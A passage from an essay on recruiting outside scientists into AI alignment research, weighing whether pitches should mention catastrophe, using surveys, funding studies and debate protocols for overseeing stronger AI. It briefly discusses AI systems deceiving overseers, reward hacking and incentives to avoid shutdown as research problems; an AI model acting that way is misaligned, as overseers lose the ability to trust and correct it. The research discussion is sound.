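An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. The term comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who explained it in his Harvard lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). Judges disagree about liberty and equality, but they have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. Sunstein observed that they usually manage this by agreeing on the result and on a narrow reason for it. In politics, people can agree to protect an endangered species even though some feel obliged to nature itself, some want a stable ecosystem and some hope the species will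 yield a medicine. When judges disagree on an abstraction, Sunstein wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), they move to something more particular. A problem-first recruiter does the same by going back to the error bound if the physicist says that talk of extinction is silly.

People can also agree on a general principle and disagree about particular cases. Sunstein points out that everyone knows murder is wrong, but people are divided over abortion. Similarly, almost everyone accepts that AI should be safe, but that principle doesn't help anyone decide which experiment to run. An invitation to derive a bound for one network is much closer to the agreement on particular cases that Sunstein had in mind.

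One of Sunstein's cases resembles the making of the 2016 list. The US Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged it to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence on how small differences in punishment affect crime. So the commission based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Olah and his co-authors likewise collected problems that their colleagues already considered reasonable.

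This made agreement possible in both cases. But Sunstein warned that agreement doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and that the commission may have carried earlier judges' ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. Researchers could inherit their sceptical colleagues' blind spots in the same way.

Such agreements also have more chances to break down in research. A case is over once the judges agree on who wins, but researchers who agree on a problem still have to decide what counts as solving it and what to do next, and their reasons for caring affect both decisions. Imagine that two colleagues build a detector for reward hacking that catches 95% of cases in a customer service system, and only then have reason to notice that they disagree about whether the job is finished. One wanted a better product and thinks it is. The other is worried about catastrophe and wants to know what the missed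 5% have in common, and whether a more capable system would learn to cheat only in the ways the detector misses.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, admit that such agreements can be brittle, because people who haven't examined their disagreement can't tell which future question will bring it back. They still recommend these agreements when people urgently need to act on a shared concern and are unlikely to settle their differences soon. They think this is true of researchers who focus on near-term AI and those who focus on long-term AI. Both groups could, for example, support more caution about publishing research that others might misuse. Some would be worried about today's criminals, and others about the eventual open release of much more advanced systems.

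Stix and Maas also appeal to history. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed closely on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. In 2003, a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a crude picture of nanotechnology as a bitterly divided field. A few selected cases can't show that unity caused the success, since many other things affect whether governments sign a treaty. The missile scientists also had concrete goals to agree on, and alignment researchers can get closer to that with a specific test or theorem than with a general wish for safety.

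Stix and Maas describe incompletely theorized agreements as a stopgap, and they worry that adopting one too early may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to something better. If the physicist had spent an afternoon arguing with the recruiter about extinction, she might have picked a more important problem. People may also agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", that commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas consider this the worst of both worlds, because people then neither act nor discuss what divides them. They also acknowledge that others might dispute their assumptions that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying debates will stay unresolved for now.

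### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

Work on a present problem can help with a later one even when the two problems differ. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that researchers were mistaken to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. They argued that people who worry about the long term should pay attention to present work, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect what happens later, and that people who worry about the near term could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. This claim is weaker than the argument above and easier to defend. For example, a rule that makes companies report small AI accidents might help a government handle a large one, even if the large one had a different technical cause. But the claim is less useful to someone recruiting physicists,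 who needs a technical problem that near-term and long-term concerns share.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the distinction between near-term and long-term concerns because people who use it conflate four matters of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Present systems could have very long-term effects, for example if biased software made an inequality irreversible. Researchers who expect superintelligence within three years, as some now do, belong to the "long-term" camp even though they are worried about the near future.

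Confusing these questions can lead people to argue past each other. Etzioni cited survey data against Bostrom's view of superintelligence, arguing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk at that time.

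A concrete problem answers some objections and not others, so a recruiter needs to know which objection a scientist has. Part of Andrew Ng's point about overpopulation on Mars was that nobody could work productively on something so remote. An experiment that a student can run this month is a good reply to that, but not to somebody who thinks researchers should first help the people who are worst off today. That person might happily work on a problem that helps both present and future people, but would need to hear what it does for people now.

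Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that researchers state the beliefs and assumptions behind their priorities. The judges Sunstein describes are able to agree partly because they leave theirs out. A recruiter who uses the optional version of the pitch follows both approaches, but one who says nothing about their beliefs follows only Sunstein's.

### Worth solving, but how urgently?

Even when everyone agrees that a problem is worth solving, they may disagree a great deal about how much it matters. A simple formula shows this. Let $m$ be the ordinary value of solving a problem, $p$ the probability that someone gives to an AI catastrophe, and $c$ the added value of the solution if the danger is real. Then

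$$\text{value} = m + p \cdot c.$$

The figures below are invented. Noisy labels are mistakes in training data, such as a photograph of a wolf with the label "dog".

| Problem | $m$ | $c$ | Value at $p = 0$ | Value at $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noisy labels | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Detecting reward hacking | 5 | 20 | 5 | 11 |
| Detecting deception by systems abler than their overseers | 1 | 40 | 1 | 13 |

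Every value is positive, so a complete sceptic and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% can agree that all three problems are worth solving, but they rank the problems in opposite orders. If a recruiter tells the sceptic that these problems are worth solving whatever one thinks of the risk, the sceptic can believe this and still reasonably choose to work on noisy labels.

That may disappoint the recruiter. At $p = 0.3$, work on noisy labels is worth 8.6 points, but only 0.6 of those come from reducing the danger. Work on detecting deception gets 12 points from reducing the danger, twenty times as many.

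With these figures, noisy labels rank first when $p$ is below one in six, and detecting deception ranks first when $p$ is above one in five. Detecting reward hacking ranks first only in the narrow range between, but it never ranks last. For a sceptic, it scores 3 points less than noisy labels, and for someone who puts $p$ at 30%, it scores 2 points less than detecting deception. It would therefore be a sensible problem to suggest in a letter to a scientist whose views the recruiter doesn't know.

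Under the formula, a problem with a negative enough $c$ is worth solving on some views of the risk but not on others. Critch argues that progress on alignment leads companies to deploy powerful systems sooner, giving governments less time to agree on treaties. Suppose for this reason a problem has an ordinary value of 8 but a $c$ of −40. At $p = 0.3$ its value is $8 - 12 = -4$. The sceptic would be glad if somebody solved it, while the person at 30% would prefer that nobody tried. A recruiter couldn't resolve the disagreement by describing the problem more carefully, because it is about what happens after somebody solves the problem.

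### Would companies solve it anyway?

These figures measure the value of solving a problem, but a recruit adds only what other people wouldn't have done. Companies have commercial reasons to work on problems with high ordinary value. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch sees no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon will ignore whether their products can handle distributional shift. Getting one AI system to do what its user wants is also too profitable to neglect. Critch expects people to neglect problems that are "both hard and not profitable", such as getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate, especially across national borders.

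If a problem is very valuable apart from any effect on catastrophic risk, it is easy to recommend to someone who doesn't expect a catastrophe. But that value also means a company has probably already hired people to work on it, which is awkward for problem-first recruitment.

Suppose companies would do 90% of the work on noisy labels without outside help, 50% of the work on reward hacking, and 10% of the work on deception. Outside researchers can then add only the rest of each problem's value:

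| Problem | Value outsiders can add at $p = 0$ | Value outsiders can add at $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noisy labels | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Detecting reward hacking | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Detecting deception by systems abler than their overseers | 0.9 | 11.7 |

Noisy labels are now the worst research topic to choose, even for a complete sceptic. This suggests that recruiters can steer a scientist away from a crowded subject by pointing out that companies will do the work anyway, which is a good reason whether or not the scientist believes in catastrophe.

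Critch compared real research areas in a similar spirit in 2020, giving ten of them scores out of 10. One score is for how much contributions to the area help with existential safety, meaning the prevention of extinction or comparable harm from AI. Others are for neglect, which Critch measures by the technical progress an area has made relative to what it needs, and not by how much people talk about it. Six of the areas were:

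| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch rated distributional shift and side effects, both on the 2016 list, fairly low. Fairness, which people usually treat as a near-term concern, rated higher than either, with Critch arguing that research on fairness and interpretability helps make AI governance possible. A company can easily insist that nobody could meet a public demand if the techniques for meeting it are ten years away, but that claim is harder to defend if they are only a year away.

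Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said they reflected "essentially zero deference" to other researchers, so they are best read as one well-informed person's opinion. Preference learning's score of 1 would surprise many alignment researchers. Critch expected companies to use preference learning mainly for products and advertisements.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, replied in the comments that he thought Critch was assuming companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. In that case, reliability research only makes the release happen earlier. Christiano found it more plausible that companies trade reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, and it currently plans on 5 for each. If outside researchers make reliability easier to achieve, the company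 might instead release a system with 6 for reliability and 4 for speed. The public would then get a safer system, even though the company was already working on reliability.

Critch confirmed the assumption and argued that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. How well the assumption holds probably depends on the product. A company that must pass a fixed safety test has little reason to exceed it, but one choosing between a careful chatbot and a fast one may well use some of the improvement to make the chatbot more careful.

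Christiano also defended alignment work more directly, arguing that AI systems much more competent than people might try to do things nobody wants, and that this becomes less likely if developers can control what their systems try to do. He suspected that Critch's unusual rankings came mostly from unusual estimates of how large the various risks are. So two people can take extinction seriously and still disagree about whether a whole research area does much to prevent it. In the formula, they might agree on $p$ but give very different values to $c$.

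Another reply to the neglect objection is that outside researchers can keep working on the failures that remain after a company stops. A company will usually stop improving a product when more reliability no longer pays. Its customers may be content with a system that fails once in 10,000 uses, but that rate is too high for somebody who worries about a million chances of catastrophe. Outside researchers can also publish methods that a company would prefer to keep to itself. Critch's own argument about governance supports this work, since regulators can more easily demand a safeguard when a university has shown that it works. The neglect objection is therefore strong against recruiting a physicist to make a commercial product slightly more reliable, but much weaker against asking her for an error bound that covers cases the company has no reason to care about.

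## Does leaving catastrophe out of the pitch bring in more researchers?

A recruiter who has found a problem that companies neglect and that suits the physicist's skills still has to decide whether to mention extinction in the letter. Leaving it out might make her like the letter more, take the subject more seriously, or even say that she intends to work on the error bound. But the recruiter wants her to set aside her work on magnets and derive the bound, and many people who like an idea, take it seriously and intend to act on it never do.

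Most of the evidence is about how receptive researchers are to a pitch, which is easier to change than what they work on. It suggests that they are more receptive to technical problems than to talk of extinction. Nobody seems to have tested whether pitching technical problems leads more of them to change their research.

### Which introductions researchers like

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 authors from major machine learning conferences to rate introductions to AI safety. Technical pieces by machine learning researchers received the highest ratings. The top-rated was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written the 2016 list of problems. The two lowest-rated were Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case that power-seeking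 AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

The ratings don't show that problem-first recruitment brings in more researchers, though they look encouraging. They covered agreement as well as liking, and Steinhardt's posts say little about catastrophe, so a reader who doubts the danger has less to object to. Meat eaters would probably rate an essay recommending more vegetables above one arguing that meat is murder, even if the first persuaded no more of them to become vegetarian.

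Steinhardt's posts contrast an engineering approach to safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. Steinhardt argues that machine learning researchers underrate the philosophical approach. So these researchers gave their highest ratings to a text that argued for taking strange future systems seriously, even if it didn't dwell on extinction.

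The introductions also differed in author, style and technical detail, and ratings from 28 people aren't enough to tell which difference mattered. Carlsmith's argument might have come last even without any mention of catastrophe, because it was philosophy. Gates and Burns measured what researchers thought of the material, not what they did afterwards.

### Better conversations, few changes of direction

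Marius Hobbhahn had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety with academics, mostly PhD students, during a master's degree and a doctorate. These ranged from brief chats at a poster to long discussions. According to *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, academics were less likely to take Hobbhahn seriously when the conversation opened with existential risk. Some suspected a "Pascal's mugging", an argument that uses a tiny chance of an enormous loss to justify almost any demand. Academics were more likely to find the topic interesting when Hobbhahn began with uncontrollability or interpretability. Hobbhahn eventually found it easier not to mention existential risk unless somebody asked.

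Hobbhahn's suggested technical pitches leave out extinction but still raise dangerous possibilities. One is that a system may have an incentive to deceive people once it is capable enough to understand that they are training it. Another is to ask how good language models might be in ten years and what could go wrong if nobody understood them. Someone who gets interested in either question is already close to what worries people about catastrophe. A pitch about noisy labels would also avoid alarming language, but it would be much less useful to a recruiter worried about catastrophe.

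Hobbhahn also found that detailed arguments like Cotra's about how deep learning could go wrong "usually worked well" in conversation, but Gates and Burns's readers put Cotra's essay near the bottom. Perhaps the argument works better when a listener can interrupt, or when somebody like Hobbhahn picks the parts that suit the listener. The difference may also come from the samples, since Hobbhahn spoke mainly to students and found professors and postdocs the most dismissive.

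Hobbhahn was much more successful at getting a good reception than at recruiting people. Hobbhahn wrote that even people who agree that AI safety is a really big problem and know how they could contribute "rarely change their actions". Many preferred to relabel their existing work. Hobbhahn knows of people who entered the field because of these conversations, but doesn't say how many. After starting out trying to convince people to work on AI safety, Hobbhahn settled for explaining why some people do, showing listeners a few ways in, and hoping for the best.

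Much of what held PhD students back had little to do with whether they believed the argument. They had already committed to a topic, they needed publications, and they knew that many academics did not consider AI safety a serious subject. The physicist faces similar obstacles if she changes fields, and leaving extinction out of the letter doesn't reduce them.

Hobbhahn's observations are useful because they come from making the pitch many times, but Hobbhahn both chose what to say and judged how well it went. The conversations also became easier over about three years. Hobbhahn suggests several possible reasons, including a better pitch, more seniority, lower standards for success, and AI systems good enough that people could picture the danger. If Hobbhahn was also opening with technical problems more often by the end, some of the improvement that seems to come from those openings may be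 due to these other changes.

A reader who had talked about AI safety with some 30 to 50 academics replied to Hobbhahn that left-leaning colleagues often seemed more responsive to arguments about algorithmic bias or unemployment. Conservative colleagues seemed quite responsive to existential risk, which the reader attributed to their seeing civilisation as fragile. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason to doubt that any single opening argument suits all scientists.

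### What 97 researchers did after hearing about the risk

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each to present and discuss arguments for worrying about advanced AI. Almost all had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Months later, Gates followed up to ask whether they had done anything new, which was not part of the rating study. Gates describes the results in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*.

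One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates also asked many of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, and emailed most of them five or six months later.

| Outcome | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Called the alignment argument valid at some point | 55 of 95 | 58% |
| Later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs | 42 of 82 | 51% |
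| Were potentially interested in working on alignment | 13 of 55 | 24% |
| Later reported taking a new action at work | 12 of 82 | 15% |

(The totals differ because not everyone got or answered every question.)

15% of researchers said the interview led them to do something new at work, which is a lot for a single conversation. But that could be anything from reading a paper to starting a project, so the figure doesn't show how many changed their research. The researchers also judged for themselves whether the interview was the cause.

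Of the 13 people who expressed potential interest in alignment research, 11 answered the follow-up, and none of them reported a new action, though others did. This may well be chance, since at the overall rate of 15% one would expect only one or two of the 11 to have acted. Still, a recruiter who relies on expressions of interest at the end of a talk could misjudge who will act.

Of the interviewed researchers who answered questions about both the alignment argument and their interest in alignment research, 37 called the argument valid, and 12 of them (32%) were interested in the research or already doing it. So were 4 of the 13 who never called it valid (31%). This fits the idea that people can want to work on a problem without accepting the case for danger.

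But Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment, to avoid frustrating them, so the 13 sceptics who did answer may have been unusually friendly. Nobody who thought very general AI would never arrive expressed interest, though only about five of them answered the question.

The figures for later action are more confusing. Of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument, 9 reported a new action, compared with 3 of the other 35. Gates had also presented an argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The pattern was reversed for that argument, with new actions reported by 5 of the 46 people who accepted it and 7 of the other 36. Only 12 people reported new actions, so it would be unwise to base a theory on either comparison.

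At the end of the interview, Gates asked some of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything. None of the 19 who said no and later answered the follow-up reported a new action. This suggests that persuasion may matter, which would weaken the case for problem-first recruitment. But the interviews were mainly about risk, so a researcher whose views stayed the same had little to act on. An hour spent on the physicist's error bound might have given her something to do without changing her mind.

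Gates concluded that anyone who wants researchers to take up an alignment project should offer them concrete problems close to their current work instead of general philosophical ideas. The interviews support this. Almost all of the potentially interested researchers said they would need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of the uninterested researchers wanted examples of the danger in existing systems. However, every researcher in the study heard the arguments about risk. Without a comparison group that heard only about a technical problem, the interviews can't show that leaving the risk out would have produced more than 12 new actions.

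### Agreeing that researchers should be concerned

A more recent survey seems to suggest that mentioning catastrophe shouldn't put researchers off. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the detailed results). About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, but even if all of them agreed, so did roughly three quarters of the others.

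Yet 43% of the experts also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two shares add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, just as people can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of plane crashes and still want aircraft engineers to be concerned about them. But the larger group therefore includes many people who might dismiss a letter about extinction, and the survey didn't ask anyone what they would do themselves.

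The sample may also overrepresent people who already cared about the topic. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

Experts who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. If so, explaining the risk could help recruiters. But worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. Some of the relationships are also weak. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The correlation between knowing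 about it and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Field's survey also contained an experiment, and it comes closer than anything else here to a randomised test on researchers. Software assigned each participant one of four readings:

- an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on fears about alignment
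- an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor existential risk

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after the reading. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant effect from the readings. Russell's essay got the best reception. When asked what was implausible or problematic in their reading, one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

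The experts who read about catastrophe did not become noticeably more dismissive than those who read *Wired*, but the experiment was too small to show that mentioning catastrophe does no harm. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups of that size and answers as varied as these, a comparison of final answers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two readings only if it were about a full point on the five-point scale. Field also had people's earlier answers, which make smaller shifts easier to detect, but an effect of a fifth of a point would probably still have gone unnoticed.

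The *Wired* article also wasn't a problem-first pitch, since it described a technique without inviting anyone to work on one. Field measured opinions immediately after a short reading, so a text that didn't change those opinions might still have led someone to read more, or discouraged them permanently.

### What else are researchers worried about?

Few AI researchers name catastrophe when asked an open question about what worries them most. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in June and July 2024, that asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named hype, and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

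This is compatible with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which, by Field's summary, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes. Someone can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, because they think misinformation is certain and already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all, arguing that the question treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are.

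The 3% figure means that very few researchers would find their main worry in a letter that opens with extinction. A letter that opens with a technical problem doesn't do much better, because proving a bound on a model's errors won't stop criminals from misusing AI or save anyone's job. The closest matches are probably unreliable output and the difficulty of seeing inside models, which about 4% each named as their main worry. A recruiter who leaves extinction out of the letter therefore still has to make researchers care about the technical problem.

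Like Field's survey, this one doesn't measure how researchers react to a pitch. It is also more than two years old, and a researcher who wrote "hype" in the summer of 2024 may well give a different answer now.

### Does mentioning catastrophe still put scientists off?

Hobbhahn and Gates spoke to researchers mostly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Talk of very powerful AI sounds less strange now, so mentioning catastrophe may do less damage than it did then. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still thought in 2025 that mentioning it might shut researchers out, but they argued this without measuring it.

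The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Arkose, a non-profit that tried to bring experienced machine learning professionals into technical safety research. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-on-one calls with 311 of them, averaging 37 minutes each. One stated purpose of the calls was to introduce existential and catastrophic risks from AI. Staff then discussed jobs, funding, and research related to the person's own expertise.

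Just over half of the participants gave feedback straight after their first call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call, even if the call did nothing for those who gave no feedback. Arkose judged that 46% of the participants it recruited by emailing conference authors directly had no prior knowledge of AI safety, and it concentrated on explaining the large-scale risks to these people before turning to technical work. Hearing about catastrophe evidently didn't stop a good number of machine learning professionals from wanting to do more.

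But these people had agreed to a call. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. Anyone put off by talk of AI safety could have ignored the email. Those who took the call also gave their feedback minutes after talking with a friendly person who had offered to help, when people are probably at their most enthusiastic.

"Accelerated" is also a fairly modest claim. Arkose said it would consider speeding up a senior professional's involvement by one to three months a great outcome. Some participants had come through other safety programmes and might have joined the field anyway. Arkose surveyed people again six months after their calls and reported that they had taken various concrete actions, but it had no comparison group that received only a technical pitch.

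Besides explaining the risk, Arkose staff often found it useful on the calls to emphasise that safety is a serious research field, with papers at top conferences and funding available. With professors, they would often discuss grants that were open at the time. These points address the career worries that Hobbhahn kept encountering. If the calls worked, the grants and the technical overlap may have mattered more than the explanation of catastrophe, or the explanation may have made the grants seem worth applying for.

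Informal signs also suggest that scientists have become easier to talk to about the danger. The mathematician on LessWrong had some success in warning colleagues, and Gowers agreed to join Tsimerman's panel. But the mathematician was talking to acquaintances, and Gowers heard from a Fields medallist. An unknown recruiter who emails the same message should expect a colder response.

Two studies of the general public don't answer this question, because neither measured whether scientists take up alignment research. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that existential risk was the weakest of the themes they tested for mobilising people, in a sample of 1,063. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard.

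### What a proper test would take

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial that pitched alignment work to researchers with or without mentioning catastrophe, then checked what they worked on. Such a trial would not be hard to design. A recruiter could write a letter about one technical problem, add a paragraph about catastrophe to half the copies, and send the two versions at random to machine learning authors.

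Comparing the two letters would require many authors. Suppose 2.3% reply to the letter with the extra paragraph, which was Arkose's response rate, and 3.45% reply to the letter without it, an increase of half. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the recruiter would have to send about 3,300 copies of each version. At Arkose's pace of 200 to 500 emails a week, that would take about 13 to 33 weeks.

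Replies are one of the easier outcomes to test. If 15% of the people who reply go on to do something new at work, the same share as in Gates's follow-up, a trial measuring that outcome has to distinguish about 0.35% of recipients from 0.52%. It would need about 22,600 emails of each version, or 45,000 in total. That is a lot of email, but O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors to fill in their survey.

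This calculation also assumes that people who reply to either letter are equally likely to act, and they may not be. The paragraph about catastrophe could drive away the mildly curious while making those who remain more determined. If 30% of the people who reply to the letter with that paragraph do something new, compared with 15% of those who reply to the letter without it, then 10,000 copies of the first would produce 69 active researchers and 10,000 copies of the second would produce 52, even though the second gets 50% more replies.

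## How are alignment problems put into a form that an outside scientist can start on?

Whichever letter the physicist receives, saying yes means leaving her research on magnets for a subject in which she has no reputation and no papers in progress. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, tried to put a price on such moves using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH lets most scientists propose their own projects, but it also reserves money for topics it wants studied, such as opioid abuse therapy or brain tumours in children.

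*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates how much money it takes to make up for a given change of research topic. It compares who applied to each funding competition with how much money was on offer (usually $2–3 million) and how closely the topic resembled each scientist's earlier work. To make a 30% change in their research, scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants.

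Bigger budgets attracted applicants, but the topic's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) compares scientists in the top 1% for similarity with those at the 80th percentile. Being in the top 1% had roughly 100 times as large an effect on whether they applied.

I would treat the dollar figure with caution, as others have. It probably doesn't carry over to the physicist, because biomedical scientists often have laboratories and staff to redirect, while she may need only a laptop. Also, the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a "qualitatively small" change at an extra $1 million a year, but the abstract of the published paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), gives no figure and calls the necessary funding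 "substantial".

Myers also checked whether the winners changed what they worked on. An appendix by Myers explains that NIH reviewers score proposals by scientific subject, but proposals compete for money by disease, so two equally good proposals can have different chances because one institute has more to spend. Winners published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the NIH bought some years of work on its topic rather than a permanent move. This may still have been worth the extra cost, because Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists.

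Ryan Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tended to have. Their 2025 *Nature* paper, *The pivot penalty in research*, covered millions of papers and patents. They measured the distance by comparing the journals a new paper cited with those its author had cited before. The penalty has grown over five decades, and it also appeared when the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers into a new subject. Citations are an imperfect measure here, because an alignment result could be very useful to a small number of people, but a scientist's next employer will probably count them.

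None of this research compared offering scientists a well-fitting problem with giving them a persuasive argument. But an argument about extinction, however good, doesn't bring the new subject any closer to what the physicist already knows. A recruiter can do that by restating the problem, which costs less than $4 million. Gates's advice to offer researchers problems close to their current work is consistent with this.

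### From a worry to a question

Before an outside scientist can start on a worry such as "nobody knows how to check the work of a system cleverer than we are", someone has to pick out a part of it that a person could be right or wrong about. They then have to restate that part using objects the scientist's field already studies, and say what would count as an answer, such as a proof, a counterexample or a test score. The scientist will also need money, access to models, someone to ask and somewhere to publish, but these are of little use without a specific question.

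The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents alignment problems to researchers who study how much time or memory computational problems require. For most topics, it gives a summary, a reason the topic matters, a list of subproblems and some reading. One subproblem concerns the computing power that a player needs in a certain kind of debate between AI systems. The best known bound on it contains several factors, and the institute asks researchers to "shave one of these factors off or show that the bound is tight". Complexity theorists routinely do this kind of work, and they don't need an opinion about AI to begin. In another entry, the institute asks researchers to prove the suggestion that one algorithm must take exponential time, or to find a counterexample.

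Other entries leave the newcomer to find the right definition, which is hard without knowing what alignment researchers need it for. Examples include determining when different pieces of evidence are independent in practice, and formalising the intuition that deliberate mistakes are easier to guard against than accidental ones. These entries may well be more valuable, because a theorem about the wrong definition doesn't help anyone, but they are poor first problems for somebody with no contact in the field.

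### A weak judge and two strong debaters

Debate is among the best-developed ways of turning an alignment problem into a question an outside scientist can start on. Suppose an AI agent carries out a social science project and hands over a paper, a dataset and thousands of lines of code. The question is whether a person without time to check all of it can find out if the conclusion is true, with help only from other AI systems that might be lying. This leaves out other concerns, including what the agent wants.

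Complexity theorists already study how weak verifiers can question powerful provers, and the problem of a human judging AI systems can be put in those terms. The human judge becomes an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The AI systems become provers that have far more computing power and will make any claim, true or false, that helps them win.

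*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the 2016 list, works out which questions such a judge could settle. Without help, the judge can answer questions in a class called P. If a prover may supply a short piece of evidence, the judge can also confirm answers to questions in NP, much as someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one. If two provers argue opposite sides over many rounds and both play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

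Counting primes shows how a debate can help a judge. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can test a single number but has no time to test them all. The other debater, Bob, objects, so Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 97 in the lower half, which is correct, and 76 in the upper half, which is one too many. Bob chooses the upper half, and Alice has to split that too. Whenever her total is false, at least one of the two counts she gives for the halves must also be false. After ten splits only one number is left, and the judge tests it. Doubling the range adds only one more round.

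A complexity theorist can also define exactly when a debate protocol succeeds. If Alice is honest and her answer is true, she must be able to win whatever Bob does (completeness). If her answer is false, Bob must be able to win with high probability whatever she does (soundness). Neither the judge nor an honest debater should need an infeasible amount of time.

The original protocol fails the last test, because Bob has to know which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how Alice can divide a false claim so that only one part is wrong and neither debater can feasibly tell which. In its example, Alice says that an enormous number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't give him a factor, so he knows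 that Alice is lying but can't say which range she is wrong about.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols for a limited class of problems in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. A 2025 paper extended the approach to arguments that aren't too sensitive to any one part, but its guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

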